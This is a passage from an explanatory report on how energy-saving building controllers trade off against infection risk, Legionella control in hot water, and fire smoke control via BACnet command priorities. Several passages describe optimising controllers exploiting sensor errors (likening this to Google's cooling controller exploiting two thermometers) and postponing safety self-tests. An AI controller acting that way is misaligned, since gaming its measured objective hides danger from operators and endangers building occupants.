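### Patient rooms and outbreaks

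A separate document, Standard 170, covers patient and resident care areas and their related support areas. Its current edition is also from 2025, but the American Society for Health Care Engineering (ASHE, 2025) warns that authorities enforce different editions. California has its own rules, and Energy Code Ace's *4.4 Ventilation and Indoor Air Quality Requirements* refers designers of healthcare facilities to the state's mechanical code. One air-handling system can serve both a ward and an office, and the 2025 edition of Standard 170 includes a method for calculating the outdoor air for such systems.

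Hospitals can also save energy in clinical rooms when they are empty. HFM Magazine lists operating rooms, procedure rooms and some imaging rooms among the spaces where fewer air changes are considered safe under Standard 170 when unoccupied. An operating room uses a lot of air, so the saving can be large. But the room has to stay at a higher pressure than the corridor to keep dirty air out, and return to full airflow before surgery. A missed occupancy signal is much more serious there than in an office.

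Neither of these standards covers how an office should respond to an outbreak. ASHRAE wrote Standard 241 for that purpose, and ANSI's *ASHRAE Standard 241-2023* lists the 2023 version as the latest. Standard 241 defines an "infection risk management mode" for periods when disease is more likely to spread. In this mode, a building must provide a target flow of pathogen-free air for each occupant, which can come from outdoors or from cleaning the indoor air. According to ASHRAE, authorities can decide when the extra protection is necessary.

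A controller that complies with Standard 62.1 every day can still supply less air than Standard 241 would require in an outbreak, so someone has to switch it to the Standard 241 mode when one occurs.

### How airflow changes the risk of infection

Epidemiologists often estimate airborne infection with the Wells-Riley equation:

> P = 1 − exp(−*Iqpt*/*Q*)

*P* is the probability that one susceptible person becomes infected. *I* is the number of infectious people in the room, *q* is the rate at which each one releases infectious doses, *p* is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, *t* is the time in hours, and *Q* is the flow of clean air. Doses are measured in quanta, and one quantum is the amount that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it.

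In a well-mixed room with a steady supply of clean air, the concentration settles at *Iq*/*Q* quanta per cubic metre. A person who breathes *p* cubic metres an hour for *t* hours therefore inhales *Iqpt*/*Q* quanta. If the infectious doses arrive at random, the probability of inhaling none is exp(−*Iqpt*/*Q*), so *P* = 1 − exp(−*Iqpt*/*Q*).

If one infectious person releases 10 quanta an hour during a two-hour meeting, another attendee breathing 0.48 m³/h inhales 10 × 0.48 × 2 / *Q* = 9.6/*Q* quanta, where *Q* is the clean airflow in m³/h. At 600 m³/h, the dose is 0.016 quanta and the infection risk is about 1.6%. Halving the airflow to 300 m³/h doubles the dose and raises the risk to about 3.1%.

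The release rate is the least certain number here. It varies enormously between diseases and between people, and it is higher when someone is singing or shouting than when they are sitting silently. The equation is much better for comparing two airflows than for predicting how many people will fall ill.

It also assumes that everyone in the room breathes the same air, but somebody sitting next to the infectious person inhales more infectious particles than average. The Palo Alto hospital was designed to avoid complete mixing. In its patient rooms, cool air enters slowly near the floor, rises as it warms, and carries particles to the ceiling, where the system removes them. A lower airflow doesn't always mean a higher risk if the air moves differently. Hans and Pappas cite a study, led by the project's engineering firm, that found four air changes an hour with this method to be 30% to 50% more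 effective than six with ordinary overhead supply.

Filtration changes *Q* directly, because clean air does not have to come from outdoors:

> *Q* = outdoor air + (recirculated air × share of infectious particles the filter removes)

If a system reduces outdoor air from 600 to 300 m³/h but also passes 400 m³/h of indoor air through a filter that removes 75% of infectious particles, *Q* is 300 + (0.75 × 400) = 600 m³/h. The risk is 1.6% again, and the system has half as much outdoor air to heat or cool.

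Filters also increase energy use because fans have to push air through them. The Palo Alto hospital uses HEPA filters, which remove nearly all particles, in its patient towers, operating rooms, imaging areas and main lobby. The designers slowed the air through the filters, which reduced the starting pressure loss to 249 pascals, compared with the usual 374 to 498. The filters protect people only while air is flowing, so a standby mode that shuts off all supply air also stops the filtration.

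### The same room with fewer people

Fixed ventilation and occupancy-based control both meet Standard 62.1, but fixed ventilation gives small meetings an unintended safety margin. The 20-person meeting room gets 245 m³/h even when only five people use it. If one of them is infectious and the room has no filtered recirculation, each of the others has a 3.8% risk of infection over two hours. Occupancy-based control reduces the airflow to 110 m³/h, which raises that risk to 8.4%.

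Five people are less likely than 20 to include somebody infectious, and if one of them is, only four others can catch the disease. On average, the five-person meeting with reduced airflow therefore causes fewer infections than the 20-person one, but more than twice as many as it would under fixed ventilation. When it is 15 °C colder outdoors than indoors, the lower airflow saves about 1.4 kWh of heat during the meeting.

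The empty room poses a smaller problem. With a 2.7-metre ceiling, 245 m³/h replaces the room's air about 1.5 times an hour. If full airflow continues for 15 minutes after a meeting, 69% of the infectious particles remain in the air, before accounting for those that settle or become inactive. If the airflow then stops, the next group could enter a room that still contains much of what the previous group exhaled.

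Running the system for an hour before standby would reduce the remainder to 22%. The extra 45 minutes would use just under 1 kWh of heat in the same weather, and the operator could skip it overnight, when nobody is due to use the room. R-Zero's case study describes lower airflow in standby rather than a complete shutdown, so particles in the Palo Alto offices would continue to clear, though more slowly.

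### Carbon dioxide tracks people

Many demand-controlled systems measure carbon dioxide (CO₂) instead of counting people. Everyone exhales it, so the concentration rises as a room fills and falls as outdoor air dilutes it. A seated adult produces about 18 litres an hour. At that rate, 20 people in the meeting room with 245 m³/h of outdoor air would eventually raise the level to about 1,470 parts per million (ppm) above outdoors, and five people with 110 m³/h would raise it to about 820 ppm above outdoors.

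The smaller meeting has a much lower CO₂ reading, but if each meeting includes one infectious person, the individual risk of infection is more than twice as high in the smaller one. Everyone in the room exhales CO₂, but only the infectious person exhales the virus, so 20 people produce the same reading whether all of them are healthy or one has influenza.

Filters further weaken the link between CO₂ readings and infection risk. A HEPA filter removes infectious particles but not CO₂, so a well-filtered room can have a high CO₂ reading even when the infection risk is low. A device that absorbs CO₂ lowers the reading without removing infectious particles, and ASHRAE's 2023 text forbids CO₂-based control in rooms that have one.

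According to the text, this kind of control was developed to manage odour. People produce body odour and CO₂ in roughly similar proportions, so CO₂ is a reasonable guide to how much air a room needs to stay pleasant. ASHRAE derived its CO₂ limits from the required ventilation rates, and the limits vary widely. A controller may let CO₂ reach 1,500 ppm above the outdoor level in a meeting room but only 600 ppm above it in an office, although a virus is no less dangerous in a meeting room. ASHRAE warns against using these limits as indicators of indoor air quality, and it rules out CO₂-based control in healthcare spaces where an unknown number of infectious people may be present.

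A very high CO₂ reading is still useful because it usually means that a room has too little outdoor air for the number of people in it, and an operator should investigate. A low reading is much weaker evidence that the room is safe, especially in a waiting room with a few sick patients.

### Putting infections into the objective

A supervisory controller could include infection risk in its calculation, just as the home heating controllers included temperature violations. When the risk is small, expected infections are approximately *K*/*Q*, where *K* depends on how many people are present and how likely they are to be infectious. The controller would then minimise:

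> *c* × *Q* + *w* × *K*/*Q*

Here *c* is the energy needed for each unit of clean airflow, and *w* is the energy worth using to prevent one infection. The best airflow is the square root of *wK*/*c*. If the share of infectious people in the population rises fourfold, *K* rises fourfold and the best airflow doubles.

The formula also partly supports occupancy-based ventilation. Doubling the number of people doubles the expected number of infectious people and roughly doubles the number they can infect, so *K* rises about fourfold. The best airflow again doubles, so each person should get the same amount of clean air however many are present. Standard 241 also sets its target per occupant. The objection is therefore to the amount of air per person, which in Standard 62.1 is low for a season with a lot of disease.

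How much energy would it take to prevent one infection? In the earlier example, raising the airflow from 300 to 600 m³/h in a room with 20 people takes about 3 kWh of heat over two hours when it is 15 °C colder outdoors. If one person is infectious, it prevents about 0.3 infections among the other 19. The shadow price then depends on how often somebody infectious attends:

| Meetings with an infectious person | Extra heat per infection prevented |
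|---|---|
| All | 10 kWh |
| 1 in 6 | 60 kWh |
| 1 in 200 | 2,000 kWh |

Preventing a case of influenza is well worth 60 kilowatt-hours, and for a patient with a weakened immune system even 2,000 would be justified. In a season with little influenza, an office of healthy people might reasonably choose less ventilation or better filters. The energy used per case prevented would fall if the building recovered heat from its exhaust air, and it would change with the assumed release rate.

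The building's sensors don't measure how much disease is circulating, so a health authority or the hospital's infection-control staff would have to supply that information. Somebody would also have to choose *w*. The facility managers in Google's trials found it very hard to put a value on slightly warm water, and putting a value on an infection is harder. A minimum flow of clean air per person, raised during outbreaks, doesn't require anyone to agree on that value and is easier for an operator to check.

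### When sensing adds air

Companies that sell these systems can reply that most buildings ventilate too much. R-Zero says that commercial buildings are on average only about half full at their busiest, while their ventilation is sized for full occupancy. Supplying air to an office that has been empty all weekend protects nobody. This reply is convincing for the Palo Alto offices, where the saving came largely from hours when nobody was there, so most of the energy saved had probably been wasted before.

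Sensors can also detect rooms that get too little air. If 30 people use the 20-person meeting room, Standard 62.1's formula gives 335 m³/h, but a fixed system still supplies 245 m³/h. A system that counts people could raise the airflow if the fans and ducts have the capacity.

ASHRAE's 2023 rules for CO₂-based control do not require airflow above the design rate, whatever the CO₂ reading, so a system can comply even if it only ever reduces ventilation below the previous fixed level. R-Zero's published results for the hospital cover reductions in energy use and airflow, as well as comfort. They do not include how often the system raised airflow above the previous fixed level, or any measurement of the air people breathed.

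The ventilation system in the University of British Columbia's pharmaceutical sciences building increases airflow when it detects contaminants and reduces airflow when less is needed, according to UBC Facilities' *UBC wins ASHRAE award for Pharmaceutical Sciences Centre Demand Control Ventilation*. The system also shows occupants and managers the air quality in sensitive animal care areas in real time, so they can see when it has reduced ventilation too far.

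## Lower hot-water temperatures and Legionella

Ordinary building sensors cannot detect Legionella bacteria in hot water, so operators have to judge the danger mainly from water temperatures. Lowering those temperatures is one of the easiest ways to save energy.

Small numbers of Legionella bacteria are common. A survey in the National Academies' *Management of Legionella in Water Systems* (2020) detected the most closely watched type in nearly half of the American cold-water taps tested. The bacteria multiply in lukewarm water and cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, in people who breathe in contaminated droplets, such as those from a shower. Most people who breathe them in never fall ill, but about 10% of those who develop the disease die, according to HealthDay's *Fifth Death Reported In NYC Legionnaires' Disease Outbreak* (2026). The risk is higher for smokers, people aged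 50 or older, and those with weakened immune systems or chronic heart, lung or kidney disease. Many care home residents are in these groups.

*Legionella pneumophila*, which causes most cases, grows best between 25 and 45 °C, and its numbers fall at 50 °C and above, according to *Compromised Effectiveness of Thermal Inactivation of Legionella pneumophila in Water Heater Sediments*. Hotter water generally kills it faster, but in earlier tests that the paper cites, 10% to 25% of the cells in six of 12 strains were still viable after half an hour at 70 °C.

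### Hot enough for the pipes, too hot for the skin

Building codes and health bodies therefore set minimum temperatures. The Swiss figures below come from *Legionella in Hot Water Heat Pump (HWHP) Systems*, the Italian ones from *Environmental Management of Legionella in Domestic Water Systems*, and the Swedish one from Knutsson and Wallin's *Optimizing energy efficiency and legionella control in hot water circulation systems* (2026). The last row is from the CDC, the US public health agency.

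| Guidance | Storage tank | Circulating water | Tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss standard | 60 °C | 55 °C | 50 °C |
| Italian guidelines | 60 °C | 50 °C | – |
| Swedish building rules | – | 50 °C | – |
| CDC | – | above 49 °C | – |

The tank has to be hotter than the pipes because water cools on its way to the tap.

Water at 60 °C can scald within seconds, and small children and frail people may not pull away in time. CDC recommends installing thermostatic mixing valves, which add cold water, as close as possible to the taps. The pipes can then stay hot while the water at the tap is cooler. Turning down the tank also prevents scalding, but it makes bacteria more likely to grow in the tank and all the pipes.

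*Legionella in Primary School Hot Water Systems from Two Municipalities* reports Legionella in 97% to 100% of the hot-water systems in the Danish schools studied. One municipality's schools had significantly more Legionella than the other's, probably because the water temperatures differed.

### What ten degrees save

Take an invented tank that loses 2 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the room, which is at 20 °C. It loses 80 watts at 60 °C and 60 watts at 50 °C. The household's showers and washing-up need another 6 kWh of heat a day at either setting, because people mix hotter water with more cold. A heat pump also produces more heat from each unit of electricity when the water doesn't have to be as hot. With plausible efficiencies, the daily figures are:

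| | Stored at 60 °C | Stored at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in the water used | 6.00 kWh | 6.00 kWh |
| Heat lost from the tank | 1.92 kWh | 1.44 kWh |
| Heat per kWh of electricity | 2.5 kWh | 3.0 kWh |
| Electricity | 3.17 kWh | 2.48 kWh |

The cooler tank saves 22% of the electricity, or about 250 kWh a year. With a plain electric element, which produces one unit of heat from each unit of electricity, it would save only 6%. Heat pumps are quickly becoming the standard way to heat water in Europe, according to pv magazine's *Heat pumps are transforming domestic hot water production* (2026), so the incentive to run cooler tanks is growing.

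A controller with a comfort minimum of 40 °C and no hygiene minimum gains little by storing water much hotter, unless it needs to hold enough for several showers. In *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a controller that predicts hot-water demand and heats water in advance. In an occupied house, it used 37% less energy on average than storing water at a constant 60 °C. They describe the constant 60 °C as a way to ensure comfort, but it also suppresses Legionella, so anyone who replaces it needs another way to control the bacteria.

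### A controller that estimates bacteria

One option is to give the learning software no control over hygiene. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Optimal Control of Hot Water Systems* (2018) describes a controller that used about 20% less energy in real homes and, as a precaution, was not allowed to alter a health-related function of the system.

*An occupant-centric control framework for balancing comfort, energy use and hygiene* (Heidari, Marechal and Khovalyg, 2022) instead gave the learner all three objectives. On 29 weeks of data from a Swiss house, the learner saved 23.8% of energy compared with a conventional rule. An earlier version, in *An adaptive control framework based on Reinforcement learning* (Heidari, Marechal and Khovalyg, 2021), saved 24.5% while following a simple hygiene rule of heating the tank to 60 °C at least once a day.

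They replaced that rule with an estimate of the bacteria in *Reinforcement learning for occupant-centric operation of residential energy system* (Heidari, Maréchal and Khovalyg, 2022). Every hour, a model uses the tank's temperature to update the estimated concentration of Legionella, and the controller receives the result along with its other readings. Growth models often have this form:

> new concentration = old concentration × e^((growth rate − death rate) × time)

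The rates at which Legionella grows and dies both depend on temperature. Suppose, using invented rates, that the bacteria double every 12 hours at 35 °C and fall tenfold every 30 minutes at 60 °C. A tank with 100 bacteria per litre would have 6,400 per litre after three days at 35 °C, and an hour at 60 °C would then reduce them to 64. A controller that estimates the number of bacteria this way can leave the tank cool and heat it only when the estimate gets too high.

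The heat pump in this study heats water for both the taps and the radiators, and the house has solar panels. Each hour, the controller loses one point for every kilowatt of difference between the heat pump's power and the solar power. It also loses 12 points if the tank is below 40 °C, 10 if the rooms are outside 20 to 24 °C, and 10 if the estimated Legionella concentration exceeds 500,000 colony-forming units per litre (CFU/L). A colony-forming unit is roughly one live bacterium that would grow in a laboratory.

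An hour above the bacterial limit therefore counts as much as 10 kWh of grid electricity, and slightly less than an hour of lukewarm water. This ranking is strange because Legionnaires' disease can kill, whereas lukewarm water is just unpleasant. The penalty is also the same just above the limit as at 100 times the limit.

Heidari and colleagues trained the controller on ten simulated years, changing the city, the equipment and the pattern of water use each year. They then gave it 16 weeks to adapt to each of three simulated houses before testing it for four weeks. The hot-water use in these houses was based on sensor data from real homes.

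| | House 1, December | House 2, December | House 3, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving compared with a 60 °C tank | 28.9% | 40.4% | 75.7% |
| Saving compared with a 50 °C tank | 7.2% | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Highest estimated Legionella (CFU/L) | 2,060 | 49,704 | 6,764 |

These figures imply that an ordinary thermostat set to 50 °C instead of 60 °C would have saved about 23% in House 1 and 35% in House 2. Learning added roughly six percentage points in each house. Lowering the setting by 10 °C would therefore have achieved most of the winter saving without learning, but Heidari and colleagues warn that a constant 50 °C could allow Legionella to grow.

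The July saving is due in large part to sunshine, and its size is uncertain. *Reinforcement learning for the occupant centric operation of residential energy system* (Heidari, Maréchal and Khovalyg, 2022), another version of the same study, reports savings of 7% to 22% compared with the 50 °C tank.

Heidari and colleagues conclude that the savings did not compromise health, because the estimated Legionella concentrations stayed below the limit. But that limit, 500,000 per litre, which they take from a Swiss standard, looks very high. When Knutsson and Wallin deliberately infected a test system and kept it at 42 °C, the concentration reached about 23,000 per litre. The limit is more than 20 times that, and the estimated peak in House 2 is about twice that. The comparison is rough, because the laboratory method was different and the House 2 figure is a model's estimate rather than a measurement.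 Still, an estimate below the limit is weak evidence that a shower is safe.

A hard rule would be easier to check. *Federated proximal policy optimization with action masking* (Ghane, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) enforces comfort in simulated apartments by removing forbidden actions before the learner chooses. The same technique could enforce the older hygiene rule by allowing only heating when the tank hasn't reached 60 °C in the past day. A broken heat pump could still leave the tank cool, but an operator would see that in an ordinary temperature log.

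### Heat shocks and regrowth

Knutsson and Wallin tested a 70-metre loop of pipe representing the hot-water circulation in a 20-apartment building. They ran it with municipal water at 41 to 43 °C for eight weeks and detected no *Legionella pneumophila*. This supports the case for cooler water, because warmth alone did not infect the system.

The Legionella concentration reached about 23,000 per litre within two weeks of the bacteria being added. Thirty minutes at 65 °C cut it to below 100, but it climbed back to 8,700 within 14 days.

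The survivors had probably been living in biofilm, a layer of microbes on the pipe walls. Knutsson and Wallin found that bacteria in mature biofilm were 100 to 1,000 times better protected against heat than those floating in the water. The Danish Technological Institute (2023) concluded that temperature requirements for treating Legionella are too low because of biofilm.

Knutsson and Wallin recommend keeping the loop's return water at 50 °C and adding periodic heat shocks. Their energy results support this more firmly than their bacterial results, because they grew the bacteria in 42 °C water and the effect of the only shock in their weekly record didn't last. CDC's *Controlling Legionella in Potable Water Systems* advises against using heat to treat contaminated drinking-water systems and warns that no single measure is enough.

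Pipework also affects the risk of Legionella. Of 56 water samples from 31 Swedish apartment buildings, 23% contained the bacteria. Every sample from buildings with towel warmers connected to the hot-water loop contained them, compared with 12% of samples from the other buildings. Lukewarm water can stagnate in a towel warmer even when the tank is at the right temperature.

### Weeks between the setting and the patient

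Suppose a controller lowers a tank's temperature on 1 June. If bacteria enter the system and grow as fast as they did in the Swedish loop, they could be numerous by the middle of the month. Legionnaires' disease takes another two to 14 days to appear. By the time a doctor diagnoses the first case, a controller that acts every 15 minutes may have made nearly 3,000 decisions, and the June energy report will show a saving.

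Laboratory tests add to the delay. Legionnaires' disease made 90 people ill on Manhattan's Upper East Side in the summer of 2026, and five had died by late July. The city's first tests couldn't tell live bacteria from dead, and cultures could take weeks, as Christensen reported in *Dozens of New York cooling towers test positive for Legionnaires' bacteria* (2026). Officials didn't wait for the cultures before ordering the owners of 76 buildings to clean their cooling towers.

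Culture tests can also miss live Legionella. The National Academies note that heat treatment can leave the bacteria alive but not growing in a culture, so a sample taken just after a heat shock could understate how much live Legionella is in the water.

Between samples, operators have to rely on indirect indicators. The most sophisticated is an estimate of bacterial growth, which is calculated from a temperature sensor's readings, an assumed starting concentration and a growth model, without measuring any bacteria. If the sensor at the top of a tank reads 55 °C while sediment at the bottom is at 35 °C, the estimate will be too low. A controller that saves energy whenever the estimate is acceptable will tend to exploit such errors, much as Google's cooling controller exploited a disagreement between two thermometers.

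The time since the last disinfection is easier for an operator to understand. But the system may record a heat shock as done when it has only sent the command. The effect of a successful shock also wears off, at a rate that varies between buildings. The bacteria returned within two weeks in the Swedish loop, but took one or two months in earlier research that Knutsson and Wallin cite.

The temperature at the farthest tap shows whether hot water reaches the end of the pipes. Knutsson and Wallin's measurements of flow and heat loss imply that water cooled by about 4.5 °C on its way around their loop when the pump ran slowly, and by 1.7 °C when it ran fast. A controller that slowed the pump to save electricity without raising the supply temperature would leave the far end nearly 3 °C cooler, but a sensor at the tank would show no change.

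That reading can also miss problems. A sensor downstream of a mixing valve measures water that is lukewarm by design. A tap in daily use also gives no information about an unused shower in an empty bedroom, where the water stands still. A care home operator would need to know both how hot the farthest tap gets and which taps nobody has run this week.

Machine learning might combine these clues. Knutsson and Wallin cite models that predict whether Legionella is present with about 85% accuracy, but only 10% of their samples from randomly chosen buildings were positive, so a model that always predicted "no Legionella" would have been right 90% of the time there. According to *Legionella in Water Systems*, a 2026 review, the training data sets are small, specific to one site and based on laboratory cultures, and sensor networks are more useful for checking that water reaches its target temperature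 than for replacing laboratory samples.

### Cooling towers

Some of the water in a cooling tower drifts away as mist, so a contaminated tower can infect people who have never entered the building. A controller that chooses how many towers run, as Google's does, also determines which ones stand idle with still water in them.

The Canadian Press' *TTC cooling tower source of legionnaires’ disease outbreak in Toronto* (2026) reports that in August 2026, public health officials identified a cooling tower at a transit depot as the source of six cases of legionnaires' disease, because bacteria from the tower matched a patient's sample. They also found a possible connection to five cases at a nearby care home, whose operator would normally have no access to the tower's readings. The reported findings don't link the outbreak to energy saving.

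## Escape lighting and smoke control in a building that saves energy

Smoke can fill a corridor within minutes, whereas a hot-water tank that runs too cool may take weeks to make anybody ill. Nobody has time to weigh energy against safety during a fire, so engineers decide in advance that fire commands override energy-saving ones.

Suppose an accountant is working late on the sixth floor of an American office block, and at 22:10 the rest of the floor is empty. Occupancy sensors have switched off the corridor lights. An energy controller has slowed the extract fan, which draws stale air out of the floor, to 30% of full speed. Then a battery charger catches fire in a storeroom. The building, times and settings are invented, but the mechanisms come from codes, standards, manufacturers' documentation and official guidance.

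Slowing a fan saves energy because its power use falls with the cube of its speed. Airflow falls in proportion to speed and pressure with the square of speed, so at 30% speed the fan moves 30% of its full airflow, produces 9% of its full pressure and uses about 3% of its full power. In this building the same fan also has to remove smoke, which requires 90% speed.

### Sixteen slots for one fan

Many building systems communicate through a standard called BACnet, which has a rule for conflicting commands. Each output that software can command, such as a fan's speed, has a priority array of 16 slots, with slot 1 having the highest priority. People and programs write values into the slots, and the output uses the value in the filled slot with the highest priority, as OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains. If every slot is empty, the output uses a preset default.

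According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, slot 1 is for manual life-safety commands, slot 2 for automatic ones, slot 5 for protecting critical equipment and slot 8 for the building's operator. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) has the same order. Most of the lower slots have no fixed purpose, and a command that states no priority goes to slot 16. Suppose the energy controller uses slot 14:

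| Time | Event | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 14 | Winning command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Normal night operation | – | – | 30% | 30% |
| 22:14 | A smoke detector sets off the alarm | – | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 22:15 | The energy controller updates its plan | – | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| 22:31 | A firefighter stops the fan by hand | 0% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| 22:50 | The firefighter returns it to automatic | – | 90% | 25% | 90% |
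| 00:20 | The fire service resets the alarm | – | – | 25% | 25% |

This works without giving the energy controller any information about the fire. The controller can keep sending its 25% command, but the fan won't run on that command until slots 1 and 2 are empty. Like the 17 °C floor in the Indiana house, this limit doesn't depend on a weight, a forecast or a learned model.

BACnet's priority system depends on everyone using the right slot. Each command carries its own priority, and *Controlling BACnet priority levels* documents software in which the user picks the slot from a menu. If an installer set up the energy controller to write to slot 1 and nothing blocked it, the controller would outrank the fire alarm.

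Forgotten commands are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a technician looking into a noise complaint in March sets the fan to 60% in slot 8 and never clears it. The energy controller's 30% command would have no effect, and the fan would use eight times as much power every night as it would at 30%. A learning controller would also collect months of data in which its commands changed nothing. In a fire, the command in slot 2 would still override the technician's, but the fan would return to 60% afterwards.

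A forgotten command can also harm people. An operator might close the outdoor air dampers in slot 8 to keep out wildfire smoke in August and leave them closed into the influenza season. Worse, a technician who stops the fan in slot 1 during a test and forgets to release the command has disabled the fan for the next fire, because slot 1 will override the alarm's 90% command in slot 2.

Some screens show such commands. Siemens marks a manual override with an orange hand, and the software in *Controlling BACnet priority levels* turns an icon orange when somebody enters a value in slot 8 or higher. An operator can't tell from the colour alone whether the value is a technician's leftover setting or a fire command. To decide whether to clear the slot, the operator also needs to know who filled it, when and why.

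### Lights that switch off in empty corridors

The accountant needs enough light to reach the stairs. Building codes require normal lighting along the escape route whenever people are in the building and emergency lighting when the power fails, and one lamp can provide both.

American requirements come mainly from the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that states and cities adopt and amend, and from NFPA 101, the life-safety code of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). The two codes have identical requirements for emergency lighting, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Emergency lighting*. The figures below for occupied buildings and theatres are from the Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Normal Illumination*, and the figure for stairs is from Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Ten things to know about emergency illumination*.

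| Situation | Minimum light on the floor |
|---|---|
| Escape route in an occupied building | 11 lux |
| New stairs while people use them | 108 lux |
| Theatre during a performance | 2 lux |
| Emergency lighting at the start | 11 lux on average, 1 lux at any point |
| Emergency lighting after 90 minutes | 6 lux on average, 0.6 lux at any point |

Energy codes, by contrast, require lights to go off in empty spaces. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Illuminating the means of egress* describes how this conflicts with safety codes. In most cases, the IBC prohibits switching off or reducing escape lighting while anyone is in the building. NFPA 101 allows occupancy sensors on escape routes, but only if the lights stay on for at least 15 minutes after the last movement, any movement in the area turns them on, and the controls are fail-safe, so that a fault leaves the lights on.

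The fail-safe condition matters because emergency lighting normally turns on when the power fails. If a sensor misses the accountant, the corridor stays dark, and the emergency batteries do not start because the mains is still working.

Several devices can force the lights on. A battery unit lights its own lamp when its supply fails. Where ordinary lamps also serve as emergency lighting, a relay bypasses the dimmer or sensor and connects the lamps to a backup supply. The fire alarm can trigger a similar bypass while the mains is still on. The City of Phoenix's *Motion Sensor Controlled Illumination Interpretation* requires the alarm to light the escape route in any building that has a fire alarm system, and forbids occupancy sensors on outdoor escape lighting. Under rules like these, the alarm will have lit the corridor and stairs before the accountant opens the office door.

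Switching corridor lamps off saves little more energy than dimming them. Ten 20-watt lamps that light a corridor to 100 lux use 1.6 kWh over an eight-hour night. If their power falls in proportion to their light, dimming them to 11 lux would cut this to about 0.2 kWh. That 0.2 kWh is worth using to keep the corridor from ever being dark.

Escape lighting helps less as smoke thickens. In revisions to NFPA 92, its smoke control standard, NFPA (2023) suggests keeping the air clear enough for people to see a lit sign from 30 metres away and doors and walls from 11.25 metres. People can therefore see a lit exit sign from more than twice as far away as the door beneath it, but the smoke control system still has to keep smoke out of the corridor.

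### Clearing smoke with the ordinary fans

Only some offices have a smoke control system. The IBC requires one in certain cases, including atriums that connect more than two storeys, according to Rimkus' *How Smoke Control Systems Protect Buildings*. Some systems have dedicated fans that run only in a fire. Others, like the one in the example, use the building's ordinary ventilation fans, so the owner doesn't have to buy and house a second set.

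When the alarm sounds, the extract dampers on the sixth floor open and the fan speeds up to draw out the smoke. Supply fans raise the pressure on the floors above and below, so air leaks towards the fire. Building rules in Bellevue, Washington, require the system to start immediately and to operate its fans and dampers in an order that prevents damage. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integration* warns that a fan can damage the ducts or make escape doors too hard to open if it starts before its dampers open.

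The fan's speed affects how hard the doors are to open. A pressure difference of 100 pascals pushes on a 1.9 m² door with a force of 190 newtons. Because the handle is far from the hinges, someone pulling it has to overcome about half of that force, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, plus the resistance of the door's closer. The pressure has to be high enough to keep smoke out without trapping people behind doors, so variable-speed fans must go to fixed speeds in smoke control mode. ACHR News' *How Reliable Is Your Smoke Control System* adds that the speed controls and the "off" button on the drive (the electronics that set the motor's speed) should stop working in that mode.

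The alarm signal can reach the fan over a data network or through a simple switch. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How to properly integrate fire alarm systems and HVAC systems*, the wiring between the alarm panel and the fan's relay must either report a break or be fail-safe, meaning that a cut wire has the same effect as an alarm.

NFPA 92 requires smoke control panels to be "listed" under UL 864, a product standard for fire alarm equipment, which means that a laboratory has tested the model, including its power supply, its software and whether it prioritizes signals correctly. An ordinary BMS controller that freezes for an hour wastes some energy, but a smoke control panel may sit idle for ten years and then has to work the first time. The listing covers the panel and its accessories, but not the energy software that controls the same fans the rest of the time.

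Codes also require proof that the equipment responded. In Bellevue, the controls must confirm that each device operated and that power reaches it past every disconnect switch. They must also run an automatic test every week and report faults with a sound, a visible signal and a printed or similar record. Massachusetts has nearly the same rules.

### What can go wrong before the fire

The case for strict priority is that it works however badly the energy controller behaves. Even if the controller is poorly trained or its forecast is wrong, the fan still receives the command to run at 90%. Strict priority also means that no one has to decide how much energy use is justified to keep a staircase clear of smoke.

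The argument against relying on command priority is that it only determines which command the equipment follows. It cannot make a worn fan turn faster or free a stuck damper. Saving energy can affect the equipment's condition, settings and testing for years before an alarm, so the trade-off with safety remains but is harder to see.

The fan's top speed is the simplest example. Suppose an energy consultant lowers the maximum in the fan's drive from 60 to 45 hertz to limit its power. During a fire, the 90% speed command in slot 2 takes priority, and the operator's screen shows 90%. But the fan can reach only 75%, so it produces about 30% less pressure than the design requires. A sensor that only checks whether the fan is running would not detect the loss of pressure.

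An annual test that measured airflow would find this, but up to a year late. Weekly self-tests might not find it, because they generally cover only dedicated equipment. *Principles of Smoke Control Systems*, a chapter in an equipment manual, explains that ordinary ventilation fans are left out because when one fails, the people it serves soon become uncomfortable and report it.

That reasoning is much weaker in a building that saves energy. A fan at 30% speed produces 9% of its full pressure, and a fan with a slipping belt may still reach that pressure. A controller that learns to keep people comfortable may also make up for the weak fan by running another one harder. Nobody complains, so the fault stays hidden until there is an alarm and the fan has to run at 90%.

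Dampers have a similar problem. Large ones consist of several sections joined by linkages, which can work loose. ACHR News notes that if one section fails while the section with the position switch still moves, even a weekly self-test may miss the failure.

Energy software can also wear dampers out by moving them often. A damper that moves every five minutes makes about 105,000 movements a year, compared with 730 for one that opens each morning and closes each evening. But regular movement can keep a damper from seizing, and a fan that usually runs slowly puts less strain on its motor and belts, so the software could make the equipment more or less reliable overall.

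Tests are easy to put off. Joseph Hauf, an engineer, writes in *Smoke Control* (2021) that weekly self-tests are often missing when a new system is first checked, or that somebody disables them soon afterwards. He also describes arriving at buildings where the test printer had recorded the same faults week after week and nobody had acted on them. He believes people neglect tests because they expect them to disrupt the building. He advises designing a sequence that exercises each component briefly, since running every possible fire scenario would take hours.

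Skipping a test saves little energy, since a 15 kW fan running at full power for ten minutes uses 2.5 kWh. But an optimiser that minimises only energy use and peak demand would still postpone the test if it could, and the same would apply the following week. The test schedule therefore needs to be outside the optimiser's control.

A skipped weekly test matters more where inspectors rely on it. Dedicated smoke-control systems normally need a full test every six months and shared ones every year. The City of Henderson, in Nevada, may accept a five-year cycle for dedicated systems if the owner documents the weekly self-tests. If nobody reads the results, a broken damper could go unrepaired for most of those five years.

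### How often smoke control fails

Hauf describes only his own experience as an engineer, gives no counts, and does not blame energy software for the neglect. A New Zealand pilot study, *Escape route pressurisation systems*, used fire records, property files, a site visit and interviews with inspectors. In buildings with these systems, flame and smoke spread less beyond the room or compartment where the fire began, but the study could not establish whether the systems saved lives. It also found recurring operational problems like those reported in other countries.

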